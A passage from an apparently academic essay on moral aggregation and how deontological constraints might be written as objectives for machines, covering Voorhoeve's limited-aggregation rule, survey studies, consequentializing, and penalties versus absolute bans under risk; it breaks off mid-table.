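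The theorem also does not establish that everyone counts equally. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but her weight must fall to a tenth of its previous value to leave W unchanged. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until someone decides how much of Ann's utility matches one unit of Ben's. Harsanyi proposed that the observer imagine being each person in turn, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Gips's complaint that nobody could compare people's happiness in common units applies fully here. The economist Amartya Sen added that utility in this technical sense need not measure how well someone's life goes, so the sum in the theorem is not necessarily a sum of welfare.

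### Repeated choices and small risks

Derek Parfit gave an argument for summing that needs much less theory. Suppose we could add either a year to one person's life or a minute to everyone else's. Many people would choose the year, no matter how many others there were.

Imagine a community of 1,051,201 people who choose, once for each member, between giving that member an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. If they always choose the year, each person gains one year. If they always choose the minutes, each person gains 1,051,200 minutes, which is two years at 525,600 minutes per year. Refusing to add the minutes across people therefore leaves every member with one year less of life than they could have had.

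It doesn't automatically follow that a single choice of the year is wrong, though comparing the choices to painkillers is a weak reply. Fifty painkillers in an hour could kill someone for whom one would be harmless, but that is because the harm of each pill depends on the pills before it. A year of life for Ann is worth the same whether or not Ben has had one. A better reply is that the series and the single choice differ in who gains. Over the whole series, everyone does better with the minutes, so even someone who compares people one at a time would choose them. In a single choice, one person loses a year and nobody else loses more than a minute. Parfit's argument is therefore strong against refusing to add as a general policy when everyone gets a turn, but weaker when the same people always lose, as with patients who die of appendicitis and have no later turn.

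Defenders of summing, among them the philosopher Alastair Norcross, also appeal to risk. Suppose a billion people are about to have a migraine, and a pill would prevent it but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Most of them would take it, since people run greater risks by driving to a pharmacy for aspirin. If they all take it, we should expect about one death and a billion migraines prevented. Someone who thinks a life outweighs any number of migraines has to explain why it would be wrong to bring about the same result directly, when everyone would choose the risk that leads to it. The usual explanation is that each person has a tiny risk and a likely benefit before anyone takes the pill, but if we already know who would die, that person has only the loss.

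### The separateness of persons

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians sum harms and benefits across people because they mistakenly extend one person's reasoning about her own life to a whole society. A woman who has a tooth out to avoid a month of toothache bears the loss and gets the benefit. If Ann loses the tooth and Ben avoids the toothache, Ann gets nothing in return. This objection, known as the separateness of persons, casts doubt on Harsanyi's second premise, because it is unclear why a judgement about many people should have the same structure as one person's judgement about her own interests. It does not refute summing, because a utilitarian can agree that Ann is not compensated and still think that two toothaches are twice as bad as one.

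John Taurek went further in 1977, with the example of a drug that can save either one man who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He reasoned that nobody in the larger group stands to lose more than the one man does, and that nobody suffers all five deaths. He also held that the man was permitted to use the drug on himself if he owned it. Luptakova and Voorhoeve explain how Taurek extended this permission to bystanders, who may take up the point of view of anyone whose welfare is at stake.

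The contractualist T. M. Scanlon wanted to avoid deciding by coin toss without adding up harms and benefits across people. In his best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an accident at a television station leaves a worker, Jones, in severe pain, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that we should compare Jones's pain with what any one viewer would lose. Jones has by far the stronger complaint, so we should free him however many people are watching.

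If we compare complaints in pairs, five deaths seem no worse than one, as Taurek thought. Scanlon replied that the complaints balance when there is one life on each side, but if a second person joins one side and we still treat the choice as a tie, her presence has made no difference to what we do. She can reasonably object that we have given her life no weight.

That argument works only when the harms are equal. For unequal harms, Scanlon suggested that numbers count if the lesser harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) notes that this is hard to fit into Scanlon's contractualism, which began by comparing individuals one at a time.

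### Voorhoeve's rule

Limited, or partial, aggregation is the view that the number of people affected matters only when the harms are comparably serious. Frances Kamm had defended a version of it, and Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned it into an explicit rule with five clauses, Aggregate Relevant Claims.

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
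2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right option satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 30, and a claim to avoid a brief migraine 0.0001. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least 5% as strong as its strongest competitor.

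| Choice | Full sum | Voorhoeve's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One death or 1,000 cases of paraplegia | 100 against 30,000: prevent the paraplegia | 100 against 30,000: prevent the paraplegia |
| One death or a billion migraines | 100 against 100,000: prevent the migraines | 100 against 0: save the life |

If a migraine is a millionth as bad as a death, adding up all the harms makes a million migraines equal to one death. Voorhoeve's rule excludes the migraines, however many there are, because each is too weak a claim to count against a death.

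The 5% is arbitrary, but Voorhoeve proposes a way to decide where the line should fall. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), he suggests putting ourselves in each person's position in turn, with the extra concern for oneself that morality allows. A woman may keep the use of her legs rather than save a stranger's life, so we can sympathise with her claim when it competes with the stranger's. But she may not let the stranger die to avoid a migraine. Each of a billion people with migraines would therefore have to agree that the stranger comes first, and under Voorhoeve's rule we should save the stranger.

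A computer could easily apply Voorhoeve's rule by filtering out some claims and adding up the rest. But this would not be an outcome-maximising procedure, which gives each outcome a fixed value. Under Voorhoeve's rule, preventing a billion migraines has a value of 100,000 when the only alternative is to do nothing, and 0 when the alternative is to save a life.

This can produce circular choices. Suppose a severe impairment has a strength of 10.1 and a mild one a strength of 2. Severe impairments are relevant to death, and mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. The rule then favours curing 1,000 severe impairments over saving one life, and curing a million mild impairments over curing the 1,000 severe ones. Yet it favours saving the one life over curing the million mild impairments, so no assignment of a single number to each outcome could fit all three choices.

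Voorhoeve answers that curing mild impairments while someone dies is a different option from curing them while others stay severely impaired, and Tomlin reports this answer with approval. Describing the options this way removes the circle. Including the moral judgement in the description of the outcome preserves the as-if claim here, as it usually can.

### Adding people to both sides

Tomlin's own objections concern groups whose members have claims of different strengths. In an example using the numbers above, group A is one dying person, whose claim has a strength of 100, and group B is ten people with severe impairments, whose claims total 101, so B narrowly outweighs A.

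Now one person with a mild impairment joins A, and a billion people with the same impairment join B. The newcomer in A competes only with the people in B, whose strongest claim is 10.1, so her claim of 2 is relevant and raises A's total to 102. The billion newcomers in B compete with a dying person whose claim is 100, so their claims are irrelevant and B's total stays at 101. We now have to help A, even though B gained far more people.

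The obvious repair is to compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. The mild impairments in both groups then no longer count, and B wins again. But Tomlin has a lifeboat case in which this version also goes wrong. The crew can reach either 100 people with mild impairments, whose claims total 200, or ten people with severe ones, whose claims total 101, so it sets off towards the 100. On the way, it learns that one of the 100 is also dying. The mild impairments are irrelevant next to a death, so the total for that group falls to 100, against 101 for the other. The crew then has to turn the boat around because it has learned that it could save a life as well by continuing.

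Tomlin tried two more versions and found reversals in both. He fears that no version can both give equal claims equal weight and ensure that an extra claim never counts against the group it joins. Joe Horton presents a wider dilemma, which *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes and answers. On some versions of limited aggregation, a losing group can overtake the winner even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than the winner does. On others, two losing groups can together beat the combination of the two groups that defeated them separately.

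One repair, sequential claims-matching, matches claims in order of seriousness. Van Gils developed it, partly with Tomlin, building on ideas from Victor Tadros. The strongest claims cancel out against relevant claims on the other side, then the strongest remaining claims do the same, until only one side has any left. In the billion-person case, the death nearly cancels out the ten severe impairments, and the procedure then clearly favours B because it has almost all of the mild ones. In the lifeboat case, the death again cancels out most of the severe impairments, so the crew can keep going.

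A drawback of matching is that a trivial claim can decide who lives. Kamm imagined two dying people, A and B, and enough medicine to save only one. If B gets it, a little will be left over to cure a third person's sore throat. The claims of A and B cancel out, but nothing on A's side matches the sore throat, so matching requires us to save B. Kamm thought a sore throat was too minor to deprive A of an equal chance of being saved.

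Liao and Lim (2024) use a threshold instead in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe views of this type as setting a fixed level of welfare and giving any gain below it priority over any gain above it. If severe impairments fall below the threshold and mild ones above it, the lifeboat heads for the severely impaired group from the start and never turns around. But then even the tiniest improvement for one person just below the threshold outweighs enormous improvements for any number of people just above it.

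Summing all claims in full avoids these problems, because adding a claim to a group always raises its total. However, it has an implausible implication in a much simpler case, that we should let someone die to prevent enough migraines. Tomlin's reversals require mixed groups and close margins, but mixed groups are common in hospitals and lifeboats. Anyone who still judges that the person should be saved from death, whatever the number of migraines, therefore needs considerable confidence in that judgement.

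### Survey evidence

Defenders of limited aggregation often call that judgement common sense. Voorhoeve reviewed four surveys that bear on whether it is.

In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many cures of a lesser illness would equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 36% said that no number of cures for a minor cyst on the hand would be enough, but that some number of cures for a painful, non-fatal brain tumour would. However, the question was about benefit, and someone can believe that a billion cures bring more benefit than saving ten lives but still think it wrong to choose the cures.

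In 1998, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Ángel López-Nicolás asked 83 Spanish students whether they would save ten newborn babies or treat a very large group of other people, such as 100,000. A majority chose the babies when the others had moderate pain, but chose the others when they had a much worse condition. The researchers published only the majority answers, so it is unclear how many students changed their choice.

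Laura Damschroder and colleagues surveyed 827 Americans in 2007. Of these, 40% said they would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than cure any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. Only 7% said they would still cure the ten if the alternative was curing up to a million people of paraplegia. Most people who chose the ten over a million others also chose them over any number of people in the world. Voorhoeve calculated from these answers that about a fifth of respondents were partial aggregators. He treats this as a minimum because a paralysed foot is not a minor harm.

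In the fourth survey, Frank Cowell and colleagues asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether it would be good for every rich person to lose £1, however many there were, so that one poor person could gain a large sum. A third said yes but rejected the principle that the worst-off should always come first. However, a rich person may not notice losing £1, so some of these students may have thought there was no harm to weigh against the gain.

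Luptakova and Voorhoeve designed a survey to avoid these problems, with a final sample of 389 UK adults. Respondents advised a health system on whether to fund treatment for a fatal immune disorder or for a lesser condition, which was a nail disease in one question and paraplegia in the other. They first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Anyone who chose the fatal disorder then stated how many cures of the lesser condition would make the programmes equally good. They could also answer that no number would, or that some number would but they did not know which.

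For the nail disease, 71% answered that no number would be enough, compared with 13% for paraplegia. Based on each person's two answers, 33% were partial aggregators, 12% were full aggregators, and 12% always put the fatal disorder first. The other 44% fitted none of these views, mainly because many gave equal priority to saving 100 people from death and 100 from paraplegia. Taurek's view could explain some of those answers. On that view, someone who is permitted to save her own legs rather than a stranger's life may also be permitted to rank the two equally for others. The percentages depend partly on how to classify people who thought the two conditions almost equally bad. On a stricter count, the partial aggregators fell to 25% and the full aggregators to 10%.

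*Partial Aggregation*, by Kneer and Viehoff, reports three experiments in the United States, which recruited 383 people and analysed the answers of 324. In the first, 77 people advised a doctor who could open only one operating room. They could enter how many patients with the lesser illness would justify treating that group instead, or answer that no number would. When the other group was ten patients with appendicitis, 94% answered that no number of patients with cysts would be enough, and 68% gave that answer for patients with brain tumours. Across six such comparisons, 58% answered that no number would be enough in some but not all, 39% gave that answer in every one, and 3% always gave a number.

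The 68% is hard to reconcile with the 13% who refused to trade lives for any number of cases of paraplegia in the British survey. One likely reason is that Kneer and Viehoff did not offer the answer "some number, but I don't know what it is", so people who could not think of a figure may have chosen "no number". Another is that 39% of the British respondents had already ranked death and paraplegia equally and never reached the question. Kneer and Viehoff also excluded 50 of their 127 recruits. In both studies, most people refused to trade lives for trivial ailments and few followed the full sum throughout, but the share who are partial aggregators is much less certain.

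Kneer and Viehoff based their second experiment on the sore throat case. Sally has one dose of antidote and can reach only one of two women with deadly snakebites. One woman's husband has a headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally also has an aspirin. Half of the 109 participants read this version, and 55% of that half wanted Sally to toss a coin. When the husband instead faced a mild headache every week for the rest of his life, 22% chose the coin and 67% wanted Sally to save his wife and treat him.

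The result counts against sequential claims-matching, which would send Sally to the couple with the headache in both versions. It also supports Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, because a coin toss does not raise expected total welfare. But the drop from 55% to 22% looks like a trade-off between fairness and health. People may value a fair chance more than avoiding a half-hour headache but less than avoiding a lifetime of weekly ones. An outcome-maximising procedure could copy this trade-off if it scored fairness as well as health.

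Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, tested aggregation in cases where saving several people means killing one. Their subjects rejected Taurek's claim that the number of victims is irrelevant. They distinguished less sharply between the switch and footbridge cases than earlier writing suggested, and when they considered the two together, their answers tended to converge on the view that neither sacrifice is permissible. Few thought there was an unqualified duty to throw the switch. According to the blog post *To push or not to push* (2015), 18% of their subjects judged it permissible to push the man, a much smaller share than would sacrifice him in the 42-country study, so the wording and the sample evidently affect the results a good deal.

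Kelman and Kreps found a firmer contrast between killing and saving. Subjects clearly thought it permissible to save more people rather than fewer when they could simply do so, and often thought it desirable, though rarely a strict duty. Considering these rescues alongside the trolley cases also made subjects more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Much of people's reluctance to aggregate in trolley cases may therefore be reluctance to kill.

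### A principle or a poor grasp of large numbers

No one can picture a billion migraines, and Parfit and John Broome both warned against trusting intuitions about very large numbers. There is evidence that people handle such numbers badly. Barneron (2015) cites a study in which people were willing to donate about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. One explanation is that people imagine a typical member of the group, such as a single bird covered in oil, and this image doesn't show how many others there are.

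If that is why people refuse to add up migraines, their refusal doesn't count against continuity. They would be trying to add and failing when the numbers got too large, and a machine that added correctly would correct their mistake. But if they are following a principle like Voorhoeve's, a machine that added up the migraines would make a mistake that they avoid.

According to Voorhoeve, the first explanation would need the perceived total to have a ceiling. Even if each additional cure seems less important than the one before, the total can keep growing without limit. This happens with the square roots in the war dilemma's rightness function, and with logarithms, which roughly describe people's untrained sense of number. Suppose instead that curing *n* cysts seems to have a value of 50*n*/(*n* + 1,000). A thousand cures then have a value of 25, and a billion just under 50, so no number of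 them could match ten lives with a value of 100. If the formula for brain tumours has 500 in place of 50, more than 250 cures outweigh the ten lives.

A mind that worked like this would still give every option a number and choose the highest. People who answer "no number would be enough" may therefore still be maximising something, but not a plain sum. A learning system that assumed a plain sum would misinterpret their answers, however many it had.

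The surveys rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that people ignore numbers altogether. In Damschroder's survey, 93% of respondents would let some number of paraplegics, up to a million, outweigh ten quadriplegics, and in the war dilemma people responded sensibly to exchange rates between millions of lives. All of these results fit a version in which the total weight of each kind of harm has its own ceiling. But Voorhoeve found no direct evidence for such ceilings, and research on the sense of number suggests that perceived number grows logarithmically, without a ceiling.

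Voorhoeve proposed two tests that could separate the explanations. One uses his idea that a claim is relevant if a person could permissibly put it ahead of the stronger one. People who think no number of lost fingers outweighs a life should then also think they would have to give up a finger to save a stranger. If their view instead comes from being bad with numbers, there is no reason to expect this link.

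Kneer and Viehoff ran this test in their third experiment, with 138 participants. First, 66% judged that a hospital should save one patient with a head injury rather than any number of severed fingers. All participants then stated the greatest harm they would be morally required to accept to rescue someone from a burning building. Among those who had refused to add up fingers, 41% named something less serious than losing a finger, contrary to Voorhoeve's prediction. Among those who had been willing to add them up, 60% did. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction he predicted, but the correlation across the whole scale of sacrifices was only 0.16 and narrowly missed significance. Kneer and Viehoff conclude that the data do not clearly support his account, but add that a survey could not refute it as a moral argument, because the argument concerns which sacrifices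 morality actually requires.

The other test uses the circle of choices described above. Someone with a ceiling for each kind of harm gives each group a fixed value, so if she prefers curing a million minor ailments to curing 1,000 moderate ones, and curing the 1,000 to saving one life, she must also prefer curing the million to saving the life. Someone following Voorhoeve's rule can have the first two preferences and still choose to save the life. Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment came close to this test by comparing every pair of four illnesses. But there were always ten patients with the more serious illness, so no participant compared the same large group of moderately ill patients with both a life and many minor ailments.

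Even a clear result would leave the moral question partly open, because Voorhoeve bases his rule on imagining one person at a time, the same habit that is supposed to make people neglect numbers. He argues that sympathy has to work this way, since we can put ourselves in another person's place but not in the place of a group. A utilitarian sees this as a limitation that arithmetic overcomes, while Voorhoeve thinks it is how we notice that none of the billion people with a migraine could decently ask for the cure if a stranger had to die for it.

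## Prohibitions and personal duties written as an objective

Voorhoeve's rule is for deciding whom to help. Most people also believe that there are limits on what a helper may do to others while helping, and that everyone owes more to some people than to the rest. A father may not kill a stranger whose kidneys would save two patients, and he should pull his own child out of a river before somebody else's. Both beliefs look hard to fit into an outcome-maximising procedure, because what they require depends on who is acting.

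### The paradox of deontology

One obvious way to include rights in the procedure is to give every violation a negative score. Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and thought it missed what matters about rights. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) illustrates the problem with a case in which a woman can stop somebody else from killing two innocent people only by killing one herself. If violations are simply bad, she should kill, because one violation is better than two. Nozick held that rights are instead "side constraints", which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of having fewer violations.

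If killing is so terrible that nobody may do it even to save lives, it seems odd to forbid a killing that would make killings rarer. Samuel Scheffler pressed this difficulty in 1982, and it is now known as the paradox of deontology. According to *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024), the most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative. Ann's aim is that she does not kill, and Ben's is that he does not, whereas a utilitarian gives both the aim that there be few killings. Duties to family and friends have the same form, since Ann has a duty to her children and Ben to his.

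This answer describes the structure of a constraint but doesn't explain why anyone should have such an aim. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, add that people have a special responsibility for what they do that they don't have for what they fail to prevent. Others base the constraint on the victim, and argue that the victim is not there for other people to use.

### Rewriting a theory as a ranking

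Many consequentialists reply that they can accept all these verdicts and still maximise. In 1993, James Dreier described a method for doing this, which is to take whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant and count them among the action's consequences. Philosophers call this consequentializing. It requires a broad idea of an outcome, which includes the act itself and everything else that would be true if the agent performed it. Portmore (2007) argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works for any plausible theory.

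Giving broken promises a bad score does not fully capture a person's duty to keep their own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so a score that treated them all alike would favour breaking Abe's, but most people think he should keep it. The ranking of outcomes therefore has to be relative to the person choosing. Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise first, while a bystander has no reason to do so.

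The table applies this to someone who can prevent five killings by committing one. The scores are invented, and each cell compares killing with refraining.

| Scoring rule | Other people would commit the five | The agent would commit the five later |
|---|---|---|
| Every killing scores −1 | −1 against −5: kill | −1 against −5: kill |
| The agent's own killings score −10, others' −1 | −10 against −5: refrain | −10 against −50: kill |
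| A killing the agent commits now scores −10, all others −1 | −10 against −5: refrain | −10 against −5: refrain |

The second rule protects the victim only when other people would commit the killings being prevented. Suppose a man knows that he will give in to a gang and kill five people next month unless he kills one person today. He kills someone in either case, so the heavier penalty on his own killings strengthens the case for killing today. To forbid today's killing, the score has to depend on when a killing happens as well as who commits it.

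As a result, his scores change over time. A killing that counts as −1 today will count as −10 when the moment comes to commit it. The single function V has become a family of functions, one for each person and each moment. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, points out that relative rankings also give up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism.

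Some deontologists would accept the second rule. D'Alessandro cites several who think we have a duty to commit one violation if that is the only way to avoid committing more later. D'Alessandro warns that a machine following this view might harm people now to stop itself from doing worse later.

Permissions are harder to rewrite as an objective than prohibitions. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman with a high tolerance for a painkiller needs both her tablets to relieve her pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away would do twice as much good, but it seems permissible for her to keep them. Schefflerian utilitarianism gets this result by giving each option two scores. The first counts only other people's welfare, and the second counts everyone's but multiplies the agent's own by ten. An option is permissible unless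 another beats it on both scores. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, and giving them away scores 2 and 2, so both are permissible. The theory ranks outcomes, but it does not maximise a single score.

### Theories that resist rewriting

Brown argues that the recipe has limits, and that this helps consequentialists, because a view compatible with every moral theory would be empty. Brown defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of complete possible worlds on which the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available. Brown proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions and identifies familiar theories that violate each one.

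1. **Agent neutrality:** which worlds it is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing. Suppose Ann violates a right in one world and Ben violates one in another. A side constraint requires Ann to choose the world in which Ben is the violator, and Ben to choose the world in which Ann is.
2. **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right. If rights are absolute and two of them conflict, every option is wrong.
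3. **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, *y* is never right while *x* is available. Suppose an option is right whenever it produces at least 80% of the greatest welfare available. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the cutoff is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the cutoff falls to 80, and 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available.

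Consequentializers answer the neutrality objection by ranking outcomes relative to each agent, as in the table. Brown replies that this leaves far too many rankings. Ann never makes Ben's choices, so the theory doesn't settle how an outcome for Ann compares with an outcome for Ben, and countless rankings fit equally well. So there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. This is a serious problem for anyone defending consequentialism as a distinctive moral theory. It matters less for continuity, because the as-if claim requires only that each person's judgements fit some function.

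Dilemmas are a problem for the as-if claim too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Dreier considers theories with dilemmas implausible, so he sees no need to rewrite them. Martin Peterson would use a circular ranking, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so that another option always outranks the one the agent chooses. But as with the circular choices under Voorhoeve's rule, no set of numbers can fit this ranking.

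*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories cannot be rewritten as a substantive form of consequentialism with the same verdicts.

### Whether a matching ranking explains anything

Even a successful rewriting may explain nothing, because the simplest way to construct the ranking requires already knowing which acts the original theory permits and forbids. It places the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every available forbidden act. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made a related objection in the early twentieth century. They argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong, so their badness cannot be what makes it wrong.

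Theories can also be rewritten in the other direction. On one interpretation of Kant, right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we assume an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory. If such rewriting were evidence that deontologists are really maximisers, it would be equally good evidence that utilitarians are really Kantians.

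Some consequentializers are happy to accept this. Dreier thinks the two versions of a theory differ only in the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Seth Lazar rewrites deontological theories so that decision theory can extend them to cases of uncertainty, and he does not claim that the ranking explains the verdicts. Portmore has more to defend because he believes the rewritten theory.

Portmore's method is to adjust judgements about what people should do and judgements about which outcomes they should prefer until the two agree. Suppose we think that a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. We would then have to revise one of these judgements. Because judgements about outcomes can sometimes change judgements about what to do, the ranking of outcomes isn't simply derived from the latter.

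Christopher Howard objects that such a theory still misidentifies the agent's reason. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless a woman kills a sixth, her reason for refusing seems to be about the sixth person, not about her own wish to keep her hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the consequentializer's reply that she ought to prefer not to use the sixth person because she owes him respect, and that killing him is wrong because she ought to have this preference. This reply answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it makes the preference nearly redundant, since the respect she owes him would explain the wrongness by itself.

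Of the three continuity claims, the rewriting supports only the as-if claim, and even that claim requires functions that refer to who is acting and when, and fails for theories with dilemmas. The rewriting does not support the mechanism claim, because the choices of the woman who lives by her grandmother's rulebook also fit a ranking, though she calculates nothing. A ranking that merely copies people's judgements does not support the justification claim, because it always matches those judgements and so cannot be used to correct them. Portmore's kind of ranking could be used to correct them, but only if people are better judges of what to prefer than of what to do.

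*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) starts from a stronger assumption, that the ideal course of action is the one with the greatest sum of welfare over time. It treats deontology and consequentialism as efficient strategies for agents who cannot compute this ideal. It therefore treats a ban on killing as a shortcut rather than a constraint, without arguing for this.

### Hard constraints, priority orderings and penalties

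There are at least three ways to write a prohibition for a machine to follow. Let B(*a*) be the good that option *a* does and N(*a*) the number of violations it involves.

- A hard constraint removes every option with a violation and chooses the highest B(*a*) from the rest.
- A priority ordering chooses the option with the fewest violations and uses B(*a*) only to break ties. Its technical name is lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in this way, by the first letter and then the second.
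- A finite penalty chooses the highest value of B(*a*) − λN(*a*), where λ is the cost of one violation.

| Situation | Hard constraint | Priority ordering | Finite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are certain and one option has no violation | Best option without a violation | The same | The same if λ exceeds any good a violation could add |
| Every option has a violation | No answer | Fewest violations | More violations if they do enough good |
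| Every option has some risk of a violation | No answer if any risk counts | Lowest risk at any cost | More risk if it does enough good |

Suppose a theory allows someone to kill an innocent person only to save 1,000 or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that we can represent this theory by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as a death that the agent merely allows. In a village of 900 people, this penalty would always lead to the same choices as an absolute ban, but in a city it might not. If there is no limit to the good at stake, no finite penalty can match an absolute ban.

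A finite penalty can express even an absolute ban if the value of saving lives has an upper limit. Suppose that value rises towards 100 but never passes it, however many lives are saved, while killing an innocent person scores −1,000. Adding the scores will then never favour an act that is certain to kill an innocent person.

Many deontologists reject an absolute ban because it would forbid killing one person to save a million. D'Alessandro describes two alternatives. Moderate deontologists give harming much more weight than benefiting, but not infinitely more, which amounts to a finite penalty. Threshold deontologists keep the ban until enough is at stake, and then judge the act by its consequences.

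A penalty and a threshold can differ enormously. A penalty of 1,000 lives per killing would justify fewer than 1,000 killings to save a million people. If the ban instead lapses completely once a million lives are at stake, it would be right to kill 900,000 people to save the million, but wrong to kill even one to save 999,999. A threshold deontologist can soften this jump by weakening the ban gradually, but the view then becomes more like a penalty.

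In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney thinks finite weights give up most of what is distinctive about deontology. They do reduce the disagreement with utilitarians over killing to how large the penalty should be. But they leave the agent-relative part of deontology intact, because someone can attach the penalty only to her own killings and still refuse to kill one person to prevent two murders by others.

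### Absolute bans under risk

People seldom know for certain whether an act will violate a constraint. Anyone who drives a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. An absolutist cannot forbid every act that carries such a risk, because nearly every act does. Tarsney notes that permitting every act that might turn out to be innocent would be no better, since the constraint would then forbid almost nothing.

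A priority ordering doesn't help. If it ranks avoiding killing above everything else, an ambulance driver should stay parked while a school burns if driving would even slightly raise the chance of a fatal accident. Mark Colyvan and colleagues propose instead giving forbidden acts a utility of minus infinity. But minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so in an expected-value calculation a one-in-a-billion risk of killing would count the same as near certainty. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* raises the problem of risk for any reason, moral or not, that supposedly outweighs every amount of some other good.

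The natural fix is a probability threshold, so that an act is wrong only if the chance that it violates the constraint is above, say, 10%. In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith objected with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He believes that he may shoot someone who is trying to kill others, but may never shoot someone who endangers them unknowingly. He cannot tell whether either skier means to kill.

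Suppose each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. The risk of each shot is below the threshold, so the marksman may take it. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%, so he is not allowed to shoot both. If we reply that he should judge each shot separately, Jackson and Smith can suppose that one bullet would hit both skiers. That shot carries an 11.6% risk and is forbidden, although two shots with the same effect would be allowed. The number of bullets should not affect whether he may save twenty people.

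Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. Each skier faces a risk of 6%, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Michael Huemer replied that their proposal favours spreading risk among many people. With the same threshold, it would allow someone to impose a 9% risk of death on each of 100 people, killing nine on average, but not an 11% risk on one person. The original problem also returns when several acts endanger the same person.

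Any particular threshold also looks arbitrary. Tarsney asks how a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be entirely acceptable if a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. D'Alessandro adds that a threshold gives a machine no basis for choosing the less harmful of two forbidden acts, such as causing a thousand deaths rather than human extinction.

Tarsney's own solution is to derive the threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that day. In this example, keeping a promise is better than any other outcome, and breaking one is worse. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5.

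| | He promised | He did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Both have a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting could be worth more than 20. Painting therefore dominates when the probability of a promise is 50% or higher. Below 50%, painting does not dominate, because the game is more likely to be worth at least 20.

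This makes the threshold much less arbitrary, but also very lenient. A 49% chance of breaking a promise to paint a house may be tolerable, but few people would accept a 49% chance of killing someone, which the simplest version of the argument does not rule out.

A finite penalty allows more risk when more good is at stake. With λ at 1,000, an act that does 1 unit of good is acceptable if the risk of killing is below 0.1%, and an act that does 50 units is acceptable if the risk is below 5%. Capping the value of the good at 100 makes the penalty work as an absolute ban on certain killing, but the problem with the two skiers then returns. Suppose saving ten people is worth 70, saving twenty is worth 90, and each shot carries an expected penalty of 60. Shooting one skier scores 70 − 60 = 10, and shooting both scores 90 − 120 = −30. The marksman should therefore shoot either skier, but not both,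 and let the other ten people die. Without the cap, the second shot would be worth as much as the first, but saving enough lives could then justify a certain killing.

### The rainforest experiment

Most of these problems arise when every option causes some harm. In *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, Berman and Kupor (2020) asked 380 people online to imagine being a government agent choosing between two proposals for feeding the hungry. For some participants, one proposal would feed 100 families without harming the rainforest, and the other would feed 500 but destroy an acre. For the rest, the proposals would feed the same numbers but destroy one acre and two acres respectively. In both versions, destroying one more acre would feed 400 more families. When participants could avoid harm entirely, 46.1% accepted destroying the extra acre, compared with 78.4% when they could not.

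Berman and Kupor found the same pattern in other choices. The table gives the share of people who accepted the additional harm.

| Additional harm and benefit | Harm avoidable | Harm unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
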